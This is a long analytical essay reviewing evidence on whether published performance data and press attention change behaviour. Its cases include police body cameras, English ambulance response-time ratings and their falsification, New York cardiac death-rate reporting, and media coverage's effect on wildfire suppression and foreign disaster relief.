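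### Cameras on police officers

Many reformers hoped that being recorded by body-worn cameras would calm both police officers and citizens. According to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*, the most cited evidence for this was a 2012 trial in Rialto, California. That trial assigned cameras to shifts, so the same officer could work with a camera one day and without one the next. Habits formed while wearing a camera might have carried over to days without one, which would make the comparison less reliable.

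In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock describe an experiment that randomly assigned individual Washington DC police officers to receive a camera (1,189 officers) or not (1,035). They randomized officers within each of the seven police districts and several special units, and measured results over 212 days, starting when each district received its cameras in 2015 or 2016. Officers largely kept to their assignments. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, and the others 14.

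The cameras made no detectable difference. The best estimate was 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints rose by an estimated 57 per 1,000 officers, which could also be due to chance. Official records were the source for these outcomes, so they would not show a change in force that officers never reported.

One objection is that officers without cameras often worked near colleagues who had them. About a third of calls involved both groups, so the cameras might have restrained everyone. In that case, use of force and complaints should have fallen across the whole department after the cameras were introduced, but they did not. Phones and security cameras may also have already had whatever effect body cameras could have. Yokum and colleagues looked at night work, when fewer people are filming, and again found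 no effect.

Other trials have found effects in both directions. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* combined trials from several countries and found no reduction in force and more assaults on police. Barak Ariel and colleagues analysed ten experiments and attributed increases in force to officers' discretion over their cameras. *Do body cameras change police behaviour?* (Cain, 2026) reports that, after a television investigation into excessive force, New South Wales police promised to limit that discretion by making recording mandatory whenever officers use force or a police power.

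*Body cameras may have little effect on police and citizen behaviors* (2020) summarises a review of 30 studies that found cameras had no consistent effect on police use of force. Complaints fell, but the reviewers could not tell whether officers were behaving better or citizens were reporting less. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, pooled 18 studies of police reforms, ten of them on cameras. Use of force fell by 11% on average, with an interval from a 25% fall to a 5% rise, but this average includes other reforms such as training, so it does not isolate the effect of cameras.

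The most favourable result in that review, a 31% fall in force and complaints combined (interval 8% to 48%), comes from two camera trials in which officers volunteered. Both trials assigned the cameras at random among the volunteers, so the result can't be explained simply by better officers choosing cameras, but it may apply only to officers willing to wear one. Studies of compulsory reforms found an average fall of 8%, and the difference from the volunteer trials was not statistically significant.

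Probably none of these trials tested public scrutiny. At the rate that Yokum and colleagues report, the DC officers with cameras would produce about 790,000 videos a year, and watching them all would take roughly 80 people working full time. An officer can safely assume that nobody will watch most of her encounters. The footage belongs to her employer, and outsiders usually see it only after a complaint, a prosecution or a death. A camera therefore makes public exposure possible in the rare case that goes badly wrong, whereas the Wisconsin report put every hospital's rating in the newspaper.

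The camera trials are also a poor test of Tetlock's theory. His participants expected to discuss their reasons and had five minutes to think about each issue. An officer in a struggle may have a second or two, and usually nobody will ask her to explain. The null result in Washington is good evidence that recording alone does little there, but weak evidence about what would happen if the department published each officer's record.

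### Rare disasters, high stakes and long adaptation

Births and police encounters happen often enough for researchers to compare groups within a year or two, but disasters are too rare for this. Suppose a state has 100 fire departments, each with a 2% chance a year of facing a catastrophic fire, and researchers publicise the performance of 50 of them. Each group would have about one such fire a year, so it would take about twenty years to observe twenty in each. Researchers could measure drills or inspections much sooner, but they would have to assume that these predict how a department performs in a catastrophic fire.

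The stakes are also hard to reproduce in an experiment. Tetlock's participants risked an awkward conversation with a stranger, whereas a commander deciding whether to evacuate a town may be thinking about deaths, lawsuits and the end of her career. Researchers can't ethically assign that pressure at random. Stronger pressure might make her more careful or lead her to follow the expected course without thinking, and the laboratory results support either possibility.

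The experiments were also short compared with the time institutions have to adapt. The DC trial measured seven months, and the Wisconsin follow-up covered two years. Over a decade, a hospital could improve its maternity ward, or it could learn to code difficult cases in ways that raise its score. Officers could get used to their cameras, or departments could learn to use the footage in training. Schillemans, in *Calibrating Accountability*, observes that governments have spent increasing amounts on accountability without noticeably better performance. This is discouraging, but there is no comparison group, and governments may well add oversight where agencies are already failing.

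## Published scores for ambulances and emergency heart treatment

English ambulance services were publicly rated from 2002 to 2005, which gave them time to reorganise their work and to learn how to falsify their records. The other countries of the UK adopted the same response-time target without the ratings, and Bevan and Hamblin treated this difference as a natural experiment.

### Star ratings and the eight-minute target

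Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of "category A" calls, emergencies that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. England and Wales set a deadline of 2001 for meeting this target, Northern Ireland 2005 and Scotland 2007–08.

Only England attached a public ranking to the target. Each year it gave all NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals and ambulance services) zero to three stars, based mainly on a few key targets. An ambulance trust that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got six penalty points, enough to give it zero stars. National newspapers and television reported the results. When the government first rated hospitals in 2001, the health secretary called the twelve with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. At one zero-rated hospital, nurses asked for changing rooms because people accosted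 them in the street when they were in uniform.

The table gives the number of English ambulance trusts that met each standard, out of 32 in 2000–01 and 31 in later years. The ratings did not yet cover ambulances in 2000–01. The longer limit was 14 minutes for urban trusts and 19 for rural ones.

| Standard | Place in the ratings | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
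| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Key target | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Lesser target until 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The contrast between the top and bottom rows is the best evidence that the ratings had an effect. The same trusts, with the same managers and budgets, improved greatly on the standard they could lose their stars for missing, but did not improve on the other. More money or better management in general would probably have improved both.

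The bottom row is not a perfect control, however, because less urgent calls need the same ambulances. The third row suggests that trusts may have achieved some of the improvement by responding more slowly to these calls, as the multitask model would predict. The number of trusts that met the target for these calls fell from 18 to 11 in two years, and fell again in 2004–05, when the target lapsed for six months.

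Performance stayed low outside England. England's average reached 75% in 2003. Wales never reached 75%, and the Welsh government lowered the target to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, but the service missed those targets too. Scotland reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time from 2004, and Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005–06. Bevan and Hamblin point out that all three would have received zero stars under the English system.

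Wales is a better comparison with England than Scotland or Northern Ireland because it had the same deadline as England, while theirs came later. The Welsh auditor also checked that the two countries were counting similar calls. Applying the English categories to 471,000 Welsh calls would have produced only 0.6% more category A calls. The Welsh service was not short of money by English standards, since it spent more per head than rural English services, but it still performed worse.

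The auditor found other serious problems in the Welsh service, including inflexible shifts, old ambulances that often broke down, and failed attempts to buy new equipment. Perhaps ratings would not have fixed these. But some English services had started from a similar position, and London's went from reaching 40% of category A calls in time to 75.1% after it adopted an improvement plan. Hospital waiting times followed the same pattern as ambulances, falling dramatically in England while at first getting worse in Wales and Scotland.

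Bevan and Hamblin attribute the English improvement to fear for reputations. But the government also used the published stars to threaten chief executives' jobs, so their comparison supports the broader claim that the rating system as a whole worked. They acknowledge that the effect of the job threat needs separate research. Hibbard's Wisconsin study suggests that publicity can work without such a threat, though on a much smaller scale.

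### How inspectors found altered times

The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected NHS trusts, looked for falsified records by counting how many calls each service had reached at each response time. In an accurate log, the count declines unevenly as times get longer, with no unusual change at eight minutes. In about a third of trusts, the inspectors found signs that staff had "corrected" times by hand. Some logs had a slight drop just after eight minutes, and others had a large spike at exactly eight. One log had a spike at every whole minute, but the reason was innocent, as staff there often entered times by hand to the nearest minute.

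To test whether a drop was more than chance, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of arrivals between 7:01 and 8:00, extended it over the next minute, and compared the prediction with the log. Suppose a service reached 50 patients between 7:01 and 7:10, 49 in the next ten seconds, and so on down to 45. The line would predict 249 arrivals between 8:01 and 9:00. If the log showed only 160, about 90 late arrivals would be missing, most likely because someone had recorded them as on time. In most of the cases the inspectors judged significant, the logged count was outside the range that should contain 95% of such results.

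They estimated that the worst alterations had added at most 6 percentage points to a trust's score. Bevan and Hamblin compared this with gains of up to 20 points since 1999 and concluded that most of the improvement was real. That seems right for altered times, but the test cannot detect every kind of gaming. If a control room starts the clock thirty seconds late, for example, all its times shorten equally and show no break at eight minutes.

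Trusts could also decide which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in category A varied fivefold. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms classed a call as category A only if an ambulance could get there in time, or changed the category afterwards. The inspectors found hard evidence of this at one trust. The differences persisted from 2001 to 2005, which makes comparisons between trusts unreliable. They cast less doubt on the rise in scores over time, because applying the same definition every year, whether loose or strict, would not have improved a trust's score.

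Other responses broke no rule. Staff alleged that some trusts had moved ambulances from rural areas to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. Some hospitals, which had to see emergency patients within four hours of arrival, kept them waiting outside in ambulances until the hospital was confident of meeting that target. These delays helped the hospitals' ratings but kept ambulances from answering other calls.

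Ambulance service staff continued to alter response times after the practice was discovered. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, an audit found that six of the 31 trusts had misrecorded their response times. An audit of the former Wiltshire trust, published in 2007, found that control-room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and its leadership had changed at least twice since.

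Bevan and Hamblin ask why ministers did so little about a problem that witnesses had described to Parliament in 2002, and suggest that the government may have cared more about improving the reported figures than about their accuracy. Ministers had promised faster ambulances, so they too looked better when the scores rose. Whoever checks the figures should therefore probably not benefit when they improve.

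### Faster arrivals and lives saved

The government justified the target by claiming that meeting it could save up to 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 with heart attacks. Bevan and Hamblin describe the underlying research, which covered people in Scotland whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and whom an ambulance reached within 14 minutes. Only 6% of them survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that reaching them within eight or five minutes would have raised survival to between 8% and 10%.

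That is two to four more survivors for every hundred cardiac arrests, a valuable gain, but most urgent calls are for something else. The National Audit Office's *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017) found that most patients in a later category, Red 2, which included strokes and heart attacks, gained no clinical benefit from an arrival within eight minutes. It also found that response times got worse between 2011 and 2016, while five of eight national measures of patient outcomes improved. Outcomes can evidently improve while responses slow, at least when treatment is changing as well.

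Raw comparisons make speed look far more important. HealthDay's *When Every Minute Counts, More 911 Callers Are Waiting For Help* (2026) gives figures from a Washington Post analysis of American calls for suspected cardiac arrest. In 2025, about 14% of patients died at the scene when an ambulance came within five minutes, and 52% when it took up to ten. A few minutes can't plausibly explain the whole gap, given the Scottish estimate. Fast and slow ambulances serve different places and patients, and a patient who survives at the scene may still die in hospital. The Post did not link any single death to a slow ambulance.

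Bevan and Hamblin do not show that more people survived in England than in Wales. They wanted ambulance services to publish outcomes alongside response times, partly as a check on gaming, because a service that claimed much faster arrivals without restarting more hearts would look suspect. England now publishes both, and the official statistics in *Ambulance Quality Indicators Clinical Outcomes for January 2026* (2026) include how often crews restored a patient's circulation and how many patients were alive 30 days after a cardiac arrest. Comparisons between trusts may still be difficult, because the National Audit Office found in 2017 that trusts did not collect outcome data consistently.

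### The 2017 standards

Star ratings ended in 2005, but the eight-minute target lasted another twelve years and continued to influence ambulance services. According to the National Audit Office, services sent vehicles before they knew what was wrong with the patient, or sent several to the same address and then cancelled those least likely to arrive first. In 2015–16, trusts cancelled at least one vehicle in 4% to 46% of incidents, depending on the trust. Even so, services reached only 72.5% of the most serious calls within eight minutes.

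Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* (2025) describes the standards that replaced the target from July 2017, after trials in three areas. Call handlers now sort patients into four categories. For category 1, the life-threatening calls, the average response should take no more than 7 minutes, and 90% of responses should take no more than 15. For category 2, which includes strokes and most heart attacks, the limits are 18 and 40 minutes. Categories 3 and 4 cover less urgent problems and have only a 90% standard, which is two hours for category 3 and three hours for category 4.

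Using an average response time changes how much each improvement affects the score. Under the old eight-minute target, arriving after 7 minutes 55 seconds instead of 8 minutes 10 turned a failure into a success, while cutting a wait from 17 minutes to 9 made no difference to the score. Under an average, the second improvement counts 32 times as much as the first. A service also has less to gain from changing 8:10 to 7:55 in the log.

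The new rules also changed when the clock stops. Under the old rules, a paramedic on a motorbike could stop it even if the patient needed an ambulance to get to hospital, so a service could improve its score by sending whatever was nearest. Now the clock stops only when the most appropriate response arrives, which for a category 2, 3 or 4 patient who needs transport means a vehicle that can carry them.

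A service can still benefit from putting a call in a less urgent category. A 90% standard also doesn't measure how far beyond the limit the slowest tenth of responses run. This matters most in categories 3 and 4, which have no target for the average response time. In December 2022, one in ten category 3 patients waited more than eleven hours. Wankhade, Murphy and Heath, in *Written evidence (AES0028)*, told a House of Lords committee that the redesign had brought some improvement, but that response times still dominated the assessment of ambulance services at the expense of quality and outcomes.

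Performance in 2026 was better than in the worst months after the pandemic but still did not meet every standard. The average category 1 response time last met its 7-minute limit in April 2021 and passed 10 minutes in December 2022. NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) gives an average of 7 minutes 40 seconds for April 2026, the quickest since May 2021. By June the average had risen to 8 minutes 5 seconds, according to NHS England, although services had met the 15-minute standard every month since December 2024.

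Since 2023, the government has used a temporary category 2 target of 30 minutes instead of 18, much as Wales lowered its target in 2004. The average response time was 35 minutes in January 2026, according to NHS Providers (2026), and just over 29 minutes in May, according to NHS Alliance's *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026). Demand has continued to grow, and NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* (2026) reported almost 870,000 ambulance incidents in October 2026, more than in any previous month.

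Ambulance services have missed their targets for more than five years despite monthly published figures, so publication alone is not enough to keep ambulances fast. This is weak evidence against Bevan and Hamblin's argument, which was about a simple ranking that named the failing services. Ambulance services also have little control over how quickly hospitals take their patients. Even before the pandemic, in 2015–16, they lost about 500,000 hours to slow turnarounds at emergency departments.

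### Death rates after heart surgery and angioplasty

If response times are a poor guide to lives saved, an alternative is to publish how many patients die. New York State has collected these figures for heart bypass surgery since 1989 and publishes death rates for each hospital and surgeon. It later added angioplasty, in which a doctor threads a balloon into a blocked artery to open it. *Myocardial Revascularization in New York State* lists angioplasty reports for 1995, 1997 and every year from 2000.

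The published rates are risk-adjusted. Statisticians estimate how many of a hospital's patients would have died with average care, given their age and illness, and compare this with the number who died. New York names the hospitals with unusually good or bad results, but it does not rank hospitals.

By 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery of any American state. Bevan and Hamblin cite Mark Chassin's account of how four New York hospitals improved. Neither patients nor insurers had moved away from hospitals with high death rates, and almost all the effort to improve came from hospitals that the state had named as poor performers. Mediocre hospitals that were not named mostly did not use the data.

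Scotland's health service took the opposite approach and designed its reports on death rates to avoid damaging reputations. Hospital staff rarely used them, but the data were also poorer and adjusted badly for how ill patients were, which gave staff another good reason to ignore them.

Evidence from Cleveland, Ohio, which had its own hospital reports in the 1990s, gives weaker support for publishing results. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, includes a study of Medicare patients there with six serious conditions, among them heart attack, stroke and pneumonia. Being identified as an outlier was not significantly related to later changes in a hospital's death rate. In another comparison, deaths in Cleveland fell no faster than in the rest of Ohio. New York's improvement may therefore have depended on something besides naming the worst hospitals, such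 as better data or how particular hospitals used it.

Part of it may also have come from avoiding the sickest patients. The incentive to avoid them is strongest in cardiogenic shock, when a heart attack leaves the heart too weak to supply the body with blood. Suppose a hospital performs 200 routine angioplasties a year and two patients die, as expected. Ten patients in shock then arrive. Five will die if they have the procedure and seven if they do not, so treating them all saves two lives. But it also raises the hospital's recorded deaths from two to seven, and its unadjusted death rate from 1% to 3.3%.

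Perfect risk adjustment would solve the problem, because the expected number of deaths would also rise to seven. But if the statistical model underestimates how ill these patients are and predicts only three deaths among the ten, the hospital will appear to have had 40% more deaths than it should. If it refuses all ten, it will look exactly average, because the published rate covers only people who had the procedure and so leaves out the seven deaths.

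Doctors seem to respond to this incentive. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* lists Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington as states that have adopted some form of public reporting on heart care. It cites earlier findings that heart attack patients in shock were less likely to get angioplasty in reporting states than elsewhere. However, doctors in these states might have been more cautious even without public reporting.

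A policy change in New York offers a better test. The state stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock in its published angioplasty death rates, so treating them could no longer worsen a hospital's figures. If publication had been keeping doctors from treating patients they could have saved, more of these patients should have received angioplasty after the change and fewer should have died, compared with similar patients in other states.

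However, excluding patients with shock from the figures also gave hospitals a reason to diagnose shock in borderline cases. Those patients would be healthier than most people in shock and more likely to have angioplasty anyway, so relabelling them could by itself make the treatment rate for shock appear to rise and the death rate appear to fall. Researchers who rely on the recorded diagnosis can't easily rule this out.

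Defenders of publication reply that some of the avoided procedures were futile. If seven of the ten patients in the example would have died with or without angioplasty, refusing it to those seven would have caused no extra deaths and spared them an invasive procedure. Treatment rates would fall whether the avoided procedures were futile or useful, so researchers have to count deaths among everyone who has a heart attack, treated or not. Total deaths would rise if doctors were turning away people they could have helped, and stay level if the procedures were futile.

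Such counts have produced mixed results. According to *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, Dranove and colleagues' 2003 study of Medicare patients in New York and Pennsylvania found statistically marginal evidence that average mortality rose after the two states began publishing reports on bypass surgery. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, note that systematic reviews have mostly found positive effects on patients, possibly including fewer deaths, but caution that the studies vary too much for a firm conclusion. Some avoidance of very sick patients is therefore better established than any net effect on survival.

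Making publication voluntary would reduce the pressure to avoid risky patients, but also remove much of the pressure to improve. *Hospital Characteristics and Early Enrollment Trends in the American College of Cardiology Voluntary Public Reporting Program* describes an American scheme, begun in 2014, in which hospitals see their results privately before deciding whether to publish them. A hospital with a high death rate can stay out, although in New York such hospitals did the most to improve.

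Publishing deaths among all heart attack patients a hospital admits would address the incentive more directly. In the example, refusing to treat all ten patients in shock would then add seven deaths to the hospital's record, and treating them would add five. The hospital could still protect its figures by refusing very sick patients from other hospitals, so the published record would need to follow patients from the first hospital they reached.

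## Press attention during wildfires and disasters

Press attention could change the response to a large wildfire as it happens, because reporters may be asking about aircraft while the commander is still deciding whether to use them. A hospital, by contrast, usually learns its published score long after it has treated the patients.

### What fire commanders told reporters

Some commanders say press attention affects how they fight wildfires. In the Los Angeles Times' *Air tanker drops in wildfires are often just for show* (2008), experienced fire managers described pressure to order planes and helicopters onto major fires even when the aircraft would do no good. They said politicians wanted to be seen doing everything possible, and drops of water or red retardant make good television. Firefighters called such flights "CNN drops". An air tanker cost up to $14,000 a day on call and as much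 as $4,200 an hour in the air.

The article's main example is the 2003 Cedar fire in San Diego County. Duncan Hunter, a congressman whose house later burned down, phoned the Forest Service's regional aviation chief, Ray Quintanar, and demanded military C-130 cargo planes. Quintanar told him that high winds and poor visibility had already grounded the Forest Service's tankers. Hunter then went to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and over the next two days six C-130s were sent from Wyoming, North Carolina and Colorado. They flew once the weather improved. Quintanar thought they contributed little, but Hunter had no regrets.

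Both men remembered the call in much the same way, which is good evidence that a politician can overrule an aviation chief. It is weaker evidence of television's influence, because Hunter's district was on fire and he might have wanted the planes even if nobody had been filming. The claim that the planes were useless is also Quintanar's opinion, and he was the official Hunter had overruled. Above all, such testimony can't show how often this pressure works, because a reporter who asks about needless flights will hear about the times commanders gave in, and few people remember or count the refusals.

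Officials sometimes refuse to give in to press pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *Let's drop all the air-drop chatter* describes television coverage of the 2009 Station fire, when reporters repeatedly asked why more aircraft were not flying. One anchor asked when the Super Scoopers, planes on contract from Canada, would take off, although a state official had just explained that their water might wash away retardant already on the ground. Officials publicly held their position. "We're not just going to spray and pray," said Eric Neitzel, a government spokesman.

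Commanders may also be less aware of the press than these stories suggest. *Perception and management of sociopolitical risks on large fires* (González-Cabán and MacGregor, 2019) reports that respondents knew of direct involvement by influential people or groups about half the time. But 63% had not seen, heard or read any coverage of the incident at the time, or could not recall any. Coverage could still reach them through a politician who had watched the news.

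### Using other news to isolate the effect of coverage

Severe fires attract more reporters and more firefighters, and a dramatic air attack can also attract cameras. An instrumental variable avoids both problems by using only changes in coverage that are unrelated to the fire.

Suppose that reporters normally cover 40% of fires, and the average fire gets ten crews. In the week after a mass shooting in another state, they cover only 20%, and the average fire gets nine. The shooting did not make the fires milder. If it affected firefighting only by distracting reporters, the 20-point fall in coverage reduced the average by one crew, so covering a fire adds five crews (1 divided by 0.2).

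Researchers usually estimate the effect of press coverage on disaster response with two-stage least squares. The first stage predicts coverage from an event that distracts the press, and the second relates the response to the predicted coverage. Both stages adjust for weather and other differences. Researchers can check whether the event reduced coverage, but they can't fully test the exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that the event affected the response only through coverage.

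The method also magnifies chance variation, because it divides by the change in coverage, which is often small. If the average in the example had happened to be 9.5 crews instead of 9, the estimate would have halved.

The method also mainly measures the effect on fires whose coverage depends on what else is in the news. A catastrophic fire will usually stay on the front page regardless, so the method is least informative about fires like the Cedar fire, where one would expect the most political pressure.

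### Three studies of wildfires

Donovan, Prestemon and Gebert (2011), in *The effect of newspaper coverage and political pressure on wildfire suppression costs*, found that press coverage and political pressure both significantly affected what agencies spent. They suggested that policies aimed at such pressures might reduce spending more cost-effectively than clearing fuel. Stein, in *Burning Budgets*, provides some independent support for the effect of politics, finding that a state's number of seats on the House Appropriations Committee, which oversees the Forest Service's firefighting money, helped determine how much was spent on fires there. However, politicians from states with expensive fires may also have more reason to seek those seats.

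Ageikina studied fires from 1999 to 2014, using the status reports that incident teams file. UC Davis' *The effects of sociopolitical pressure on wildfire suppression efforts in the U.S* reports 18,000 incidents. As an instrument for newspaper coverage, she used news of major events that happened just before a fire was discovered and competed with it for space. More coverage led to significantly more personnel, but she found no significant effect on aircraft.

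A 2024 doctoral dissertation covers 265 fires that started between 2017 and 2019, using data from the first quarter of each firefighting campaign, a total of 4,336 days. Its instrument for press coverage is the week after a shooting that killed at least ten people, or after either of two other major domestic events. Recorders on large air tankers logged every retardant drop. The dissertation reports no discernible effect of coverage on drops or daily spending.

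| | Donovan and colleagues | Ageikina | 2024 dissertation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Newspapers | Newspapers | Online news and national television |
| Instrument for coverage | Distance from the fire to the newspaper's city | Major events just before the fire's discovery | Mass shootings and two other events |
| Response | Suppression costs | Personnel and aircraft | Tanker drops and daily spending |
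| Result | Significant effect | More personnel, no significant effect on aircraft | No significant effect |

The dissertation makes a good objection to the instrument used in 2011. Distance from a city should affect how much a newspaper writes about a fire, but it also affects what the fire threatens. *Priorities and Effectiveness in Wildfire Management* (Plantinga, Walsh and Wibbenmeyer, 2022) compared more than 1,400 fire perimeters with the location of homes and other assets. Fires were more likely to stop spreading as they approached homes, especially expensive ones, which suggests that commanders concentrate their effort there. A fire near a city could therefore cost more to fight even if no newspaper mentioned it. Statistical controls for nearby homes would reduce this problem, but removing it would require controls for everything about closeness to a city that matters to a commander.

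Even if the 2011 estimate is right, the extra spending may not be wasted, because an agency that sends more crews in response to a newspaper story may save more homes.

Mass shootings are a more convincing instrument than distance, because they have no obvious connection with how dangerous a fire is. In the week after one of the mass shootings used in the dissertation, the share of online news about wildfires in a given state fell by 0.022 percentage points, from an average of 0.05%, and the number of national networks (out of three) covering them fell by about 0.1. Randomly chosen dates had no such effect. By the usual statistical test, the instrument is strong enough to rule out severe bias.

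But an instrument can pass that test and still produce a very imprecise estimate. With all the controls included, one more percentage point of online coverage is estimated to add 9.6 drops a day, with a standard error of 7.3. A typical change in coverage is much smaller, at 0.11 points (one standard deviation), and would add about 1.1 drops a day, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 fewer to 2.6 more. Since the average is one drop a day, the data are compatible both with coverage having no effect and with a typical change more than tripling the number of drops.

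The spending estimates are no more precise. The same change in coverage would reduce daily spending by about $700,000, but the interval runs from a fall of $2.2 million to a rise of $750,000. Average spending was $344,000 a day.

The best estimate for drops supports the commanders' complaint. It implies that a fire received about 0.2 fewer drops a day, or about a fifth fewer, in the weeks when the press was distracted. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the estimated effect of coverage turned slightly negative with a smaller set of controls. Even so, the result doesn't justify the dissertation's conclusion that coverage has no effect on the average fire.

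The dissertation also argues that simple correlations exaggerate the effect of coverage, because they are statistically significant and the instrumental estimates are not. For drops, though, the instrumental estimate is more than five times the simple one (9.6 against 1.8), and it is not significant because it is much less precise. The television results can't resolve this either, because their same-day figures for drops are identical to the seven-day figures for online news, evidently a copying error.

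The true uncertainty is probably greater still. The dissertation accounts for similarities among fires in the same state, but not for the distraction shared by all fires in the same week. A shooting distracts the national media from every fire at once, so the useful information comes from a handful of weeks, containing only about 8% of the days, rather than from thousands of independent days.

The result might also miss what commanders complain about for another reason. Suppose there are 20 tankers, all in use, and coverage determines which fires get them. If news of a shooting halves the coverage of every fire, the fires still rank in the same order by coverage, and the tankers may stay where they are. The average number of drops per fire would not change, even though coverage had been moving tankers from one fire to another.

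The dissertation also tested whether press coverage affected the number of tanker requests that dispatchers could not fill. More coverage was associated with fewer unfilled requests in one version of the analysis, but the result was not significant with all the controls included.

I put more weight on Ageikina's finding about personnel than on either null result for aircraft, because her sample is far larger and her instrument is better than distance. Publicity could also plausibly affect crews but not aircraft, since managers can call in more crews from elsewhere, while the number of tankers is fixed and wind often grounds them. If so, the visible air drops known as "CNN drops" may be a smaller part of the response to publicity than the extra crews.

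### Whether the tankers help

The dissertation has much better evidence on whether retardant works. It uses 3,014 drops on fires between 2017 and 2019, and divides the land around each drop into squares 30 metres across. Commanders choose roughly where a drop goes, but exactly where it begins depends partly on wind and the pilot's timing. Land just beyond the start of the retardant line should therefore resemble land just inside it.

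The analysis first compares squares behind the line with squares in front of it, where the fire was coming from. It then subtracts the same difference for neighbouring land that got no retardant. This removes differences between the two sides that are unrelated to the drop.

Retardant reduced the chance that a protected square would burn by about 5 percentage points, in a sample where 59% of squares burned. Burns were about 8% less severe. Where fire crossed the line, it arrived about four hours later. Tankers delayed a fire more when ground crews were also working on it. This fits the view of Dave Kohut, a veteran fire manager, who told the Los Angeles Times that retardant slows a fire but people put it out.

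The reported standard errors for these results round to zero, which can't be right for samples of about 9,000 squares. If the squares were independent, the margin of error on the 5-point reduction would be about 4 points either way. It may be smaller, because neighbouring squares tend to burn together. Fire that went around the retardant into the comparison land would make the drops look more effective than they were, but a separate check that allowed for wind direction suggested this did not explain the result.

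These findings make it hard to argue that air drops in general are only for show. The estimated cost was about $89,000 for each home protected, which many people would consider worthwhile. But the findings are averages over drops that commanders mostly chose for operational reasons. A drop made in high wind because a congressman demanded it may achieve much less, and no study has compared the two kinds.

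### Disasters that compete with the Olympics

The best evidence that news changes an emergency response comes from American foreign aid. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, by Eisensee and Strömberg, opens with two storms in India. The first killed about 250 people when there was little other news, and the television networks covered it. Two days later, the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released American relief. About a year later, a storm of similar size struck on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks did not cover it, and its victims received no American government relief.

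To see whether this was a coincidence, they studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about 10% of them, and about 20% received relief from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, usually the first American agency on the scene. One instrument for news coverage was whether a disaster happened around the time of the Olympic Games. The other, which they call news pressure, was the number of minutes the evening news gave to its top three stories over the next 40 days, since longer top stories leave less time for disasters abroad.

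An extra 2.4 minutes of airtime for the top stories reduced a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage was 5 points lower and the chance of relief 6 points lower. Adjusting for the numbers of people killed and affected made little difference.

From these figures, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a news story raises the chance of relief by 68 percentage points, with a standard error of 25 points, so the effect could be as small as about 20. The estimate applies only to disasters that make the news when little else is happening. It excludes the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, which would have received relief without any coverage, and many small floods, which would not have received it however much coverage they had. Across all disasters, they thought the average effect was unlikely to exceed 16 points.

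Both figures can be right. Suppose that 14 out of 100 disasters will receive relief only if they are on the news. The average effect of coverage is then 14 percentage points. Suppose also that coverage of ten of the 100 depends on how busy the news is, and that seven of those ten are among the 14. The average effect for those ten is 70 percentage points.

A busy week for the news may also be a busy week for officials, and an ambassador might neglect a flood because of a political crisis, whatever was on television. This is less of a problem for the Olympics, and Eisensee and Strömberg's result held when they left out the four Games that had caused political disputes. It also held when they removed the busiest third of each year's news and compared ordinary weeks with very quiet ones. It is hard to see why an official would declare more disasters just because there was little news on television.

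I am slightly worried that, with the Olympics alone as the instrument, the estimated effect of a news story is 110 percentage points, which is impossible for a probability. This is probably due to chance, but I would also expect it if the Games reduced relief in some way other than by affecting news coverage.

The study measures whether victims received any relief, not how much it helped them. During most of this period, an ambassador could initially release only $25,000, but a declaration could lead to much more. In 2002, other agencies spent an average of four dollars for every dollar from the disaster office. The study also does not establish why coverage mattered. Viewers may have lobbied for aid, or officials may have wanted good publicity or taken a news story as a sign that the public cared.

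News coverage is a poor guide to need. Eisensee and Strömberg calculated that a drought has to kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that kills one, and that a disaster in Africa has to kill about 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 135 million more recent articles from 466 news sources and found that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires attracted a disproportionate share of attention, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures received less.

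### Local newspapers in India

American television viewers were not the victims of these disasters, and the victims could not vote for the officials who decided on relief, whereas readers of Indian newspapers often could. Besley and Burgess, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, studied 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. In their model, some politicians care only about re-election and help flood victims only if enough voters will find out, so a more widely read press should produce more help.

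In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% increase in public food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile, the increase was 2.28%. States with more newspaper readers also spent more on relief for a given amount of flood damage to crops.

States with more newspapers may simply have had better-educated citizens or more capable governments. Besley and Burgess controlled for lasting differences between states and for national changes from year to year, but a state could have improved its schools and its relief service at the same time. Their best evidence against this explanation is that only newspapers in regional languages mattered, while circulation in English and Hindi had no significant effect on how states responded. Education should have increased readership in every language, but regional papers were the most likely to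 report a local crop failure to the people it affected.

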